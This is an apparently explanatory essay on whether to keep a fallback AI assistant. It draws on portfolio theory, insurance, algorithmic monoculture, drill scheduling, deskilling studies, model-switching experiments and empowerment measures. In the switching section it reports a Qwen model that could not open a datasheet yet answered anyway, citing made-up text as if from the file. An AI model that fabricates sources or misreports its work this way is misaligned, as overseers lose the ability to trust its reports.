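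Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, calls the general version the "law of the average covariance". This law is also why averaging AI forecasts with a correlation of 0.78 reduces the squared error by at most 22%, however many are averaged.

When failures are rare, even a low correlation between them can greatly increase the time with no working channel. In the earlier example, where one cause stops both assistants on 0.5% of days, the correlation between their failures is only about 0.15, but it raises the time with no channel from 0.37 to 2.1 days a year. If the person adds more channels that the same cause can stop, they will still have no channel on at least 1.8 days a year.

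*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows how several models trained on one dataset can all fail the same person. Suppose an applicant to several lenders belongs to a creditworthy group that makes up one in 1,000 applicants, and the lenders' models all learned from the same 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody from that group, in which case every model may reject the applicant. Training more models on those records doesn't help, but tripling the number of records cuts the chance of missing the group to 5%. If the error comes from randomness in training instead, retraining on the same data can help.

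### A certainty equivalent for A and B

Now suppose fallback B costs one unit a day and always works. Assistant A still works on 98% of days, and a day with neither is worth 1.

| | Day with A | Day without A | Average | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100 | 1 | 98.0 | 91.2 |
| A and B | 99 | 29 | 97.6 | 96.6 |

A risk-neutral user, who cares only about the average, would drop B. It adds 29 units on 2% of days, an average of 0.58 a day, but costs 1 a day.

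The last column assumes logarithmic utility, which the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 in a paper later translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). With this utility, the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to how much someone already has. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that would be as good as the gamble. The calculation averages the logarithms of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back into units.

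For A alone, the average logarithm is 0.98 × ln 100 + 0.02 × ln 1, or 4.513. The certainty equivalent is e^4.513, or about 91.2, meaning the user would accept a guaranteed 91.2 units a day in exchange for A with its gaps. With B, the average logarithm is 0.98 × ln 99 + 0.02 × ln 29, or 4.571, which gives a certainty equivalent of 96.6. Adding B lowers the average number of units a day by 0.4 but raises the certainty equivalent by 5.4. This user would give up as much as about 6.3 units a day for B, compared with 0.58 for the risk-neutral user.

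An analysis using only mean and variance would miss most of this. Near 98 units, logarithmic utility corresponds to a γ of about 0.01, which gives nearly equal scores of 97.0 without B and 97.1 with it. Markowitz defended the method for cases where it closely approximates expected utility, which it does not do for a rare loss of 99%.

The result also depends heavily on how bad a day with neither channel is. If such a day were worth more than about 18 units, perhaps because a friend could help, the user with logarithmic utility would drop B too. The formula breaks down if B sometimes fails along with A and leaves the user with 1 − 1 = 0 units for the day. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a tiny chance of a single such day would absurdly outweigh everything else.

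### Is the user really risk-averse?

Applying the logarithm to each day separately assumes that the person lives on that day's output alone. Most people can make up for a bad day the next day. Bernoulli applied utility to everything a person has, and argued that for most people the most valuable part is their capacity to earn. One lost day hardly changes that capacity.

A fairer test applies the logarithm to the whole year's output. The table gives the resulting certainty equivalents, in units per day.

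| What happens to A | A alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Each day, a 2% chance of an outage | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| Each year, a 2% chance of losing A all year | 91.2 | 96.6 |
| Each year, a 2% chance of losing A for 30 days, then finding an equal | 99.8 | 98.9 |

In the first row, losing about seven days barely changes the year's total, so even a risk-averse user should drop B. The second row has the same average availability, but the user either has A for the whole year or doesn't have it at all, so the earlier figures apply again. The argument for keeping B therefore depends on long withdrawals. It also depends on the lack of a good replacement, because B is again not worth keeping in the third row, where one is available.

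In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson describes a colleague who refused to bet on one coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100, but offered to take 100 such bets. Samuelson proved that someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they could reach during the series should also refuse the series. More bets make an overall loss less likely, but they also raise the largest possible loss to $10,000. Splitting the original bet into smaller ones does reduce risk, for example by making 100 bets that each win $2 or lose $1.

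Scattered outages divide the risk into many small losses, because each one threatens only a day's output. A lasting withdrawal threatens a year's output or more, and the risk doesn't shrink with time. If the chance of a withdrawal is 2% a year, the chance of at least one over 30 years is about 45%.

### When there is a minimum to meet

Some functions need a minimum level of service, and a good average can't compensate for falling below it. A person who needs medicine every day can't take a double dose tomorrow to make up for one missed today. A. D. Roy's *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (Econometrica, 1952) proposed a rule for such cases. The investor names a disaster level and chooses the portfolio least likely to fall below it. *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) sets out a version in which the portfolio's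 expected final value must also be at least that level.

Suppose the person needs 25 units a day. With A alone, they fall short on 2% of days. If they also have B, and B always works, they never fall short, so under the safety-first rule B is worth keeping as long as it takes no more than 5 units a day. If the person needs 40 units, they fall short on 2% of days with or without B, so B has no value under the rule.

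The rule treats 39 units and 1 unit as equally disastrous when the minimum is 40, which makes sense for a dose of medicine but not for most office work. The rule works best when applied to one function at a time, since B may fully cover the few functions that have a strict minimum.

Roy's rule also has a rough version for investors who know only the mean and variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of falling to the disaster level or below is at most the variance divided by the squared distance from the mean to that level. For a minimum of 40, the true chance is 2% with or without B, but adding B lowers this limit from 5.7% to 2.9%, so B seems to halve the danger. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts Roy's rule to returns that don't follow a bell curve. With only two possible outcomes, the person can just count the bad days.

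### A fallback is not a shareholding

If the person had to assign B a fixed share of every day's tasks before knowing whether A would work, that share would be zero under Markowitz's condition, applied literally. Even if B were free, its average would be 68 units below A's. A's variance is about 192, so giving B any work would be worthwhile only if γ exceeded 0.35, about 35 times the value that logarithmic utility implies.

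But the person can see whether A is working before they choose, so they lose one unit a day by keeping B available, rather than 68 units for every day's work they give it. B is like a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to make a trade later.

Channels also don't divide as neatly as money. In one of Bernoulli's examples, a merchant has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. The goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if he sends them in one ship and 7,033 if he splits them between two. Splitting helps because half a cargo is worth half as much, but half a tax return is worth nothing, and half of a manual bookkeeping method may be useless to learn. As with suppliers, splitting the work can also weaken both channels.

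Insurance is a closer comparison. Bernoulli describes another merchant, Caius, shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles at a time of year when five ships in 100 are lost. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the average loss is only 500. Bernoulli calculates that Caius should buy it only if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles. B costs 1.7 times its average benefit, close to the 1.6 times for Caius's policy. Like the policy, it is a better buy for someone with few other resources than for someone who could hire an accountant at a day's notice.

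Expected utility theory assumes that probabilities are known, as Caius knew how often ships sank. *Risk and choice*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, calls this a critical limitation because probabilities are rarely known in insurance and business decisions. Markowitz explicitly left open how investors should form their beliefs, and suggested combining statistics with the judgement of practical people. Most practitioners either add rules of thumb to the basic model or avoid it, according to Palomar in *Portfolio Optimization*.

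A person can partly get around this by working out how likely a withdrawal would have to be for B to be worth its cost. For a withdrawal that lasts a full year, the risk-neutral user should keep B if the yearly chance is above 3.4%, and the user with logarithmic utility should keep it if the chance is above 0.3%. Knowing only that the chance is at least 1% is enough for the user with logarithmic utility to keep B, but the risk-neutral user would need a better estimate.

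### When everyone relies on the same adviser

Options and insurance pay off only when something goes wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found a reason a less accurate but independent channel can be useful even when the best one is working normally.

Their model has two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. Every ranking contains errors, but the algorithm's has fewer. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate still available on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up on the same list, so an error in that list can hurt both. With a separate evaluator, the second firm might spot a good candidate whom the algorithm underrated.

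The main theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second one on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a better candidate is then more likely to be left.

Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should use regardless of what the other does. Yet both firms would do better if they both used their human evaluators.

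The proof starts with a firm whose rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is no more accurate than a human, the firm prefers its own human evaluator for the sake of independence. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either. By the second condition, it does worse there than it would if both firms used humans. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than that, both firms strictly prefer it, and both end up worse off than if they had both used humans.

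The result doesn't hold for every kind of error. The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates when each candidate's score includes normal or Laplace noise. But the first condition can fail with Laplace noise and 15 candidates. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of rankings, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

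The losses in the worked examples are small. In one example with three candidates and normal noise, the total value of the two hires was about 4% lower. In another with three firms, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that the loss can be much worse if some candidates cost a firm more than they produce, because the total value can then turn negative.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) considers the case where no candidate has negative value and every source of advice is, roughly, at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. It shows that firms acting in their own interest then achieve at least half the best possible total, however many firms and sources there are. The paper calls this result reassuring, but it is only mildly so, because it still allows a loss of half.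 It does, though, rule out the extreme losses that are possible when candidates can have negative value.

For people with AI assistants, the effect arises only when they compete for the same things. Two people who use the same assistant to rank the same flats get in each other's way, whereas two who use it to write to their grandmothers don't. The second person to phone about a flat may do better by relying on their own judgment, but only if it is nearly as good as the assistant's. In the model, if the algorithm is far more accurate than the alternative, both firms do best by sharing it.

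## Readiness: whether a fallback works when needed

The comparison with insurance assumed that B works whenever A fails. But a fallback can break while nobody is using it. For example, the bank card that pays for B might expire, or the provider might change how users log in, and the owner finds out only when A fails.

### Hidden failures

Suppose such faults occur at random, at an average rate of r a year, and only a test reveals them. If the fallback worked at the last test, the chance that it has broken t years later is 1 − e^(−rt). The main channel could fail at any time between two tests, so what matters is the average of this chance over the test interval T:

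average chance of being broken = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−rt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT).

When rT is small, e^(−rT) is close to 1 − rT + (rT)²/2, and the average is about rT/2. The table uses a rate of 0.2 faults per year, or one every five years.

| Time between tests | Approximation, rT/2 | Exact average | Chance just before the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 3 months | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
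| 1 year | 10% | 9.4% | 18% |
| 5 years | 50% | 37% | 63% |

With five years between tests, rT is 1, so the exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−1)), or 37%. The approximation is much too high at that interval.

These figures assume that a test reveals every fault and that the owner repairs it at once. If the owner will need B for paying the rent, checking only that it loads is a poor test.

Each outage of A also tests B if the person switches to it. When A fails on seven scattered days a year, the person usually discovers a broken B within a couple of months. As A becomes more reliable, B goes unused for longer, so it is more likely to be broken when A fails.

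### Skills without practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about people in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves the operator of a plant to watch the machinery and take over when it goes wrong. Operators who only watch get no practice, so they may have lost their skills by the time the machinery fails. Taking over also demands more skill than routine work, because something unusual has probably happened. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of automated plants had learned by running them manually, but their successors would not. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training. She suggested short spells of manual control and simulators as remedies.

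The best-known evidence on AI and lost skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

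Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous or cancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove it.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain the result. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The two clinics with the highest initial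 detection rates also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance if those initial rates were unusually high.

Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice is a poor explanation, because the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and focused when they work without it. If so, regular manual work did not protect these doctors from this effect.

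A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
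| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. But the statistical uncertainty for the experienced doctors ranges from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian trial counted only larger polyps, and the Polish doctors may mostly have missed small ones, since their detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous growths, hardly changed. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once AI is gone. In that case, people would do worst during a short outage and recover after a lasting withdrawal.

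*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results reassuring. Detection rates without AI held up over the three years. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors also gain experience in that time, which could hide some loss of skill.

All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves, and the software only pointed things out. Someone who lets an assistant do all their accounting gets far less practice than these doctors did, so the Norwegian result gives them little reassurance.

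### Switching to another AI service

An assistant that takes over halfway through a task needs to know what the user told the first one. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) simulated 750 failures in which a Claude model took over from an OpenAI model. Each conversation began with a fact, such as the user's favourite cuisine, and ended with a question about it. The second model answered correctly 744 times when the software passed on the whole conversation, and never when it passed on only the last message.

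The zero was inevitable, because the last message alone did not contain the answer. Pandey and Singh, whose company runs software for switching between providers, describe discarding the history as standard practice. But they also write that LiteLLM, a widely used switching program, resends the identical request, and in the usual format a request contains the whole conversation. A firm that keeps its own copies can therefore avoid most of this problem. But people who use a chat app may lose access to their history during an outage, because the provider usually holds it. The test conversations had at most 11 messages, so they are a poor guide to moving a year's worth of files and instructions.

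The switching software can fail too. An early version of Pandey and Singh's system worked well with five conversations at a time. With 100, it mixed up their histories and its success rate fell to about 28%, although it recorded every request as successful.

Usage limits caused a more obvious failure. The team tried a free Gemini account that allowed 15 requests a minute as the fallback for 100 conversations. Even evenly spaced requests would have taken nearly seven minutes. The software retried every refused request every two seconds, which kept the account over its limit until the whole system crashed. Making the waits between retries longer and random solved the problem.

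*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes five failures of this kind of software, two of which produce no error message. In one of the other three, a program counts the requests in progress to stay within a limit, but doesn't subtract those that end because the provider failed. After enough failures it refuses all new requests, even though none are in progress. Five cases can't show how common such faults are, but a provider's failures trigger this one, and that is when the user needs the program to work.

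Some tools are designed in ways that make it hard to switch model providers. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code relies on features specific to Claude, and Codex on OpenAI's own request format. Aider and OpenHands can use more than 100 models through LiteLLM. OpenCode needs about 1,400 lines of code to handle the differences between providers.

A switch to a fallback can also appear to work when it hasn't. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) used three families of models to run an agent that extracts figures from electronics datasheets. Moving the agent between them caused six problems, two of which gave no error message. In one, a setting that controlled only the format of Claude's final answer stopped a Qwen model from using any tools. Qwen couldn't open the datasheet, but it answered anyway and attributed made-up text to it.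 Its figures were correct, so it passed the accuracy check, and the problem was discovered only when someone read the log of its actions.

After Ye and Lin fixed the setting, Claude and GPT-5.1 each extracted all 25 figures correctly in three runs. Qwen averaged 19, mainly because of a known software fault, but got 24 or 25 with its reasoning mode turned off. The models were close substitutes only after someone had found and fixed the faults. A good test of a fallback therefore includes checking how it reached its answers.

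Permissions take time as well. B can't pay a bill until the owner gives it access to the bank account, and many owners will reasonably withhold that access until A fails. Firms also have to complete security and legal checks before using a new model. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* recommends a separate review of this kind for any fallback.

### How much quality a switch costs

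*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* measures the gap between a model and its fallback on a rating scale where the average model scores 50 and one standard deviation is ten points. A fallback two points behind the main model is therefore close, and one ten points behind is clearly worse. The ratings come from public tests, which cover only 24 of the 41 types of work in the paper's scheme.

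They also compare models that worked separately, whereas a fallback may have to finish what another model started. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write the early replies in a conversation and another write the last, using every pairing of nine models. In a test of how well models follow instructions that build up over a conversation, switching changed the second model's success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points, compared with its rate when it handled the whole conversation. The effect was statistically significant in 18 of 72 pairings, and chance alone would produce about four.

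GPT-5-nano, a small model, did 6 to 13 points better when it took over from any of the other eight models than when it worked alone, probably because it followed the pattern of the earlier replies. This is encouraging for modest fallbacks, which may do better at finishing a task that another model began than at starting a new one.

Switching is easier with time to prepare. Verint, a company that makes customer-service software, has to replace its models about once a year as providers retire them. Casey, Roberts and colleagues tested 11 candidates to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month (*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, 2026). They rejected two for not keeping to the required output format, and others for speed or quality. The remaining five all answered more accurately than the old model. Rewriting the old instructions for one of the new models brought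 no clear improvement. The company chose two replacements because the one available in every region it needed could not process files.

Casey and colleagues had advance notice and could compare each candidate with a model that still worked. A firm that loses its provider overnight has neither advantage unless it has already run the tests.

### Staffing the fallback

The framework in *The AI Resilience Gap* identifies which dependencies regulated firms should prepare for, based on each dependency's class (substitutable, degradable or irreducible, as described earlier) and how critical it is to the service.

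| Tier | Dependency | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, with no workable fallback | Plan an exit, inform the board and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | Critical, with a substitute or a reduced service | Decide how much disruption is tolerable and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Less critical, with no workable fallback | Contain it and watch whether it becomes more important |
| 4 | Less critical, with a substitute | Monitor it as usual |

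Shelby counts human staff as a fallback only if there are enough of them, they can still do the work without AI and they practise often enough. A fallback can also be old software. A bank that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model stays in tier 2 if it keeps the rules up to date, but moves to tier 1 if it scraps them.

Shelby warns about the temptation to cut back a contact centre. Suppose a firm gets 1,000 enquiries a day, its AI assistant answers 800 of them, and each employee can answer 50. Four employees can handle the other 200. Handling all 1,000 during an outage would take 20 employees, but paying the extra 16 to wait for one would use up much of what the assistant saves. If 300 of the enquiries are urgent, such as reports of stolen cards, the firm could keep six employees and let the rest of the enquiries wait during a short outage. Cutting from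 six employees to four would make no difference on a normal day, but during an outage 100 urgent enquiries a day would go unanswered.

Shelby's tiers depend on whether the service can continue, and the ratings gap measures how much worse the replacement model is. A firm also needs to record when it last tried the fallback and how long the changeover took, since neither measure includes this.

### What financial rules require

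The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must identify alternatives, test the plans sufficiently and review them periodically. At least once a year, they must also test their plans for keeping technology running.

Shelby explains that financial firms in the UK have to identify their important services, set a limit on how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, also expects exit plans for important outsourcing contracts. These should cover a "stressed exit", for example after a provider becomes insolvent, as well as an orderly one.

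These rules cover AI that supports such services but don't apply to private individuals. For firms, a yearly test is only a minimum. If faults appear once every five years on average, a fallback tested yearly is broken 9.4% of the time.

### When drills cost more than they save

Drills take time every year, and the failure they guard against may never happen. Whether they are worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm a broken fallback would cause.

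Suppose A has one long loss every ten years, and a broken B takes ten days to repair. During the repair, the person loses the 29 units a day that B would have added, or 290 in total. Testing B every year instead of every five years lowers the average chance that it is broken from 37% to 9.4%. This saves 0.1 × 290 × 0.274, or about 8 units a year. Yearly testing adds four tests every five years, so it is worthwhile only if each extra test uses up less than about ten units.

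Checking that B's login and payment card still work might cost one unit, while working with B instead of A for a whole day costs 70. For ordinary tasks that can wait, the objection to full drills is therefore correct, and a quick check is enough.

Now suppose B is the fallback for a function where each missed day means a loss of 1,000 units, such as a small firm's payroll. A broken B then means a loss of 10,000 units, and each extra test is worth up to about 340, so even a full-day drill is easily worth running.

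More generally, let each test cost c, let long losses of A occur n times a year, and let a broken fallback cost L each time. While rT is small, the yearly cost is about

c/T + nL × rT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/(nLr)). For the ordinary tasks, this gives a one-unit check about every seven months. For the payroll, it gives a full-day drill about every ten months. A full-day drill for ordinary tasks would make sense only about once every eight years by the exact formula, which few people would bother to schedule.

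Nobody knows the right values of n and r for an AI service, so these intervals are rough. But the best interval depends on the square root of each value, so a guess for either one that is four times too high only halves the interval.

Some users can test a fallback with little extra work. A firm that replaces its model every year already needs sample questions and a way to grade the answers, so it can include the fallback among the models it tests. Casey and colleagues had to grade answers by hand only once for each set of questions, and could then reuse the results to assess other models.

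The objection is weakest for skills that take a long time to relearn. Renewing an expired card takes minutes, but suppose a bookkeeper who has forgotten the manual method needs 90 days to relearn it. If the other figures stay the same, each day of practice per year is worth up to about 89 units, more than the 70 it costs, even for ordinary work.

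## Empowerment: why a duplicate channel adds nothing

The value of a drill, like the value of B, depends on how much a lost day matters to the person. The designer of an AI assistant usually doesn't know this, because people want different things and seldom list them. Empowerment is an attempt to measure control without knowing what anyone wants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general drive for animals and robots, and researchers have since built assistants that try to increase their users' empowerment. If a fallback doesn't raise a person's empowerment, such an assistant has no reason to help the person keep it.

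### From information to control

The definition of empowerment treats an action as a message sent, and the resulting state of the world, as far as the agent can perceive it, as the message received. An action makes a difference to the extent that the result reveals which action the agent took.

Mutual information measures how many bits the received message Y reveals, on average, about the sent message X:

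I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂[p(y|x) / p(y)].

The sum runs over all pairs of x and y. Here p(x) is the probability of sending x, p(y|x) is the probability of receiving y after x, and p(y) is the overall probability of receiving y. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of p(x) can produce. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to later states:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S),

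where A is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent perceives n steps later. Taking the maximum means that empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it usually does.

Suppose a person can tell A to send a letter or not to send it, and A always obeys. If the person chooses each option half the time, each result has a probability of 1/2, every logarithm in the sum is log₂ 2, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the person sends the letter 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to guess. The even split gives the maximum, so empowerment is 1 bit, even for someone who always sends the letter. If the letter goes out whatever the person says, empowerment is 0. If A does the opposite of what it is told 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits.

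### Outcomes and routes

Without noise, each action has only one possible result. Mutual information then equals the uncertainty about the result, which is greatest when all results are equally likely. With N distinct results, the maximum is log₂ N, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their introduction to the subject, *Empowerment*.

This formula depends on the number of possible outcomes, not the number of ways to reach them. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv describe an agent on a grid that can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. In five steps it can follow 3,125 sequences of actions but end up in only 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. The other 3,064 sequences are alternative routes to the same cells and don't increase its empowerment.

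*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same point with a robot that can open several doors for a person. Two of the doors lead to the same place, so once one is open, opening the other doesn't increase the person's empowerment, even though it would help if the first jammed.

A alone offers a choice of 1,024 outcomes, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. How much B adds depends on how its eight outcomes relate to A's.

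| Channels | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| A, and B repeats eight of A's outcomes | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| A, and B adds eight new outcomes | 1,032 | 10.01 bits |
| A and B control separate things at once | 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 | 13 bits |

A fallback fits the second row, because it is meant to do some of what A does. Some real fallbacks also fit the third, such as a human helper who can visit an office in person, but a few new outcomes hardly change the total. In the last row, B might set the heating while A handles letters, so any of B's eight settings can be combined with any of A's 1,024 outcomes.

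An assistant that maximised empowerment under this model would therefore move B from backup duty to a separate job, which would add 3 bits. If the person then lost A, they could adjust the heating but not pay the rent. Their empowerment that day would still be 3 bits, because the measure counts the eight possible outcomes without considering their value. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) raise the related objection that channel capacity has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals.

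Whether B gets credit depends on what the agent perceives. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. Someone who perceives only the page gets one outcome, but someone who also feels which hand moved gets two. If the state of the world included which assistant had paid the rent, B's eight outcomes would count as new. This is a poor way to credit B, because a second app running on A's model would get the same credit. Salge and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an agent perceives every action it has ever taken. Each of its action sequences then counts as a different outcome, so its empowerment is equally high everywhere.

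### Putting failure into the model

The 10 bits describe a world in which A always works. To include failure, the model needs a second state in which A is missing. Suppose B always works, and the person sees each morning whether A is available before deciding what to do.

| | A works (98% of days) | A is missing (2% of days) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 bits | 0 bits | 9.80 bits |
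| A and B | 10 bits | 3 bits | 9.86 bits |

When A is missing and there is no fallback, the only possible outcome is that things stay as they are, so empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Adding B raises it to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The average weights each state's empowerment by its probability, as Salge and colleagues define it. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* uses the same kind of average for a model whose parts have 1 bit of control in some states and none in others.

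Empowerment can therefore reflect the risk of depending on A, but only if the world model includes the loss of A, and averaging makes the effect small. B adds 0.06 bits, or 0.6%. A's provider could add slightly more by giving A 45 new outcomes, however trivial. B was also worth almost exactly 0.6% of A's average output to the risk-neutral user, since it added 29 units on 2% of days. The match is partly a coincidence of the invented numbers, but both calculations use averaging, which gives rare large losses the same weight a risk-neutral user would.

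The logarithm gives B more weight than a plain average of the number of outcomes would. B would raise that average from 1,003.54 to 1,003.68, a gain of about 0.01%.

A shared cause of failure reduces the gain further. If B works 95% of the time, it adds 0.057 bits when its failures are independent of A's, but 0.043 bits when one cause stops both channels on 0.5% of days, as in the earlier example. The modeller has to include that shared cause, because it cannot be inferred from the definition of empowerment.

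Empowerment also accounts for a loss only if someone includes that loss in the model. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* notes that a map of how central each cell in a maze is would be little help in avoiding a predator. It suggests assuming that all actions have the same effect once the predator has eaten the agent, so that empowerment drops to zero. *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (2024) models loss in more detail for robots. Each movement has some probability of breaking the part that makes it, and every movement that needs the broken part is then unavailable. The same structure would suit an AI assistant, but the robot model assumes that one part's failure never causes another's, which is a risky assumption for two AI services.

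The averages also depend on the person seeing that A is down. If the person has to choose a channel without knowing, and can't switch later in the day, B adds less than 0.002 bits. The person gains only by always sending B's eight tasks through B, which makes those tasks slightly more reliable. Most calculations of empowerment use "open-loop" sequences, which the agent fixes in advance, so they leave out plans like "try A, and use B if A fails". An open-loop sequence can ask A to pay the rent and then ask B to pay it, but this will usually pay the rent twice. Salge and colleagues expected that allowing feedback would make little difference in most scenarios. Fallbacks look like an exception, since nearly all of their value comes from reacting to a failure.

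### Longer horizons

B would matter more in a model that covered a month or a decade instead of one day if the withdrawal were permanent, but not if the outage were short.

When the failure is an outage, a longer horizon usually makes B matter less, because empowerment over n steps depends only on the state after the last step. Suppose the horizon is 30 days and A's results last. The person can ask A for the same thing every day and will get it unless A is down on all 30 days, which practically never happens with independent 2% outages. Empowerment is then 10 bits with or without B. If each day's result counts separately, the total for the month is 294 bits without B and 295.8 with it, the same 0.6% gain.

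Mazes show the same effect. In a maze of 100 cells, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, because an agent in a dead end can reach fewer cells. With a horizon long enough to reach every cell from anywhere, all 100 cells have 6.6 bits, the dead end as much as the centre. Empowerment over a long horizon doesn't count the time lost on the way, and the harm from an outage is mostly lost time.

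A permanent withdrawal is different because the person can't wait for A to return. Suppose A disappears for good at a rate of 2% a year, nobody finds a replacement, and B stays available. The table shows the person's average one-day empowerment over different periods.

| Period | A alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10.00 bits | 10.00 bits |
| 1 year | 9.90 bits | 9.93 bits |
| 10 years | 9.06 bits | 9.34 bits |
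| 30 years | 7.52 bits | 8.26 bits |

Over 30 years B adds 0.74 bits, or about 10%. The reply is correct in this case if the calculation averages over every day in the period. If it looks only at the final state, the person could ask A for every lasting result in the first week, and a later withdrawal would make no difference. As with the certainty equivalents, the gain nearly vanishes if the person finds a replacement as good as A within 30 days.

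Long horizons also take a lot of computation, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially. With 1,024 choices a day, a 30-day horizon has 2³⁰⁰ sequences, so researchers have to approximate. One method that Salge and colleagues describe, "impoverished empowerment", keeps only the sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from them. Without noise, if several sequences lead to the same end state, it keeps just one. It therefore discards fallbacks at the first step, and they stay excluded even if a loss later in the sequence would make them useful.

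Random sampling has the opposite bias. In Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, an agent in a world of blocks estimates its empowerment by trying 1,000 random sequences and counting the places it reaches. If one sequence in 1,000 leads to a place, the agent finds that place 63% of the time. If a second route doubles this to two in 1,000, it finds the place 86% of the time. A duplicate route therefore raises the estimate, and the agent tends to prefer places it can reach in several ways. The paper points out that this makes it harder to lose access to them, although the effect is an unintended result of sampling too few sequences. The estimate rises just as much when a single fault would block both routes.

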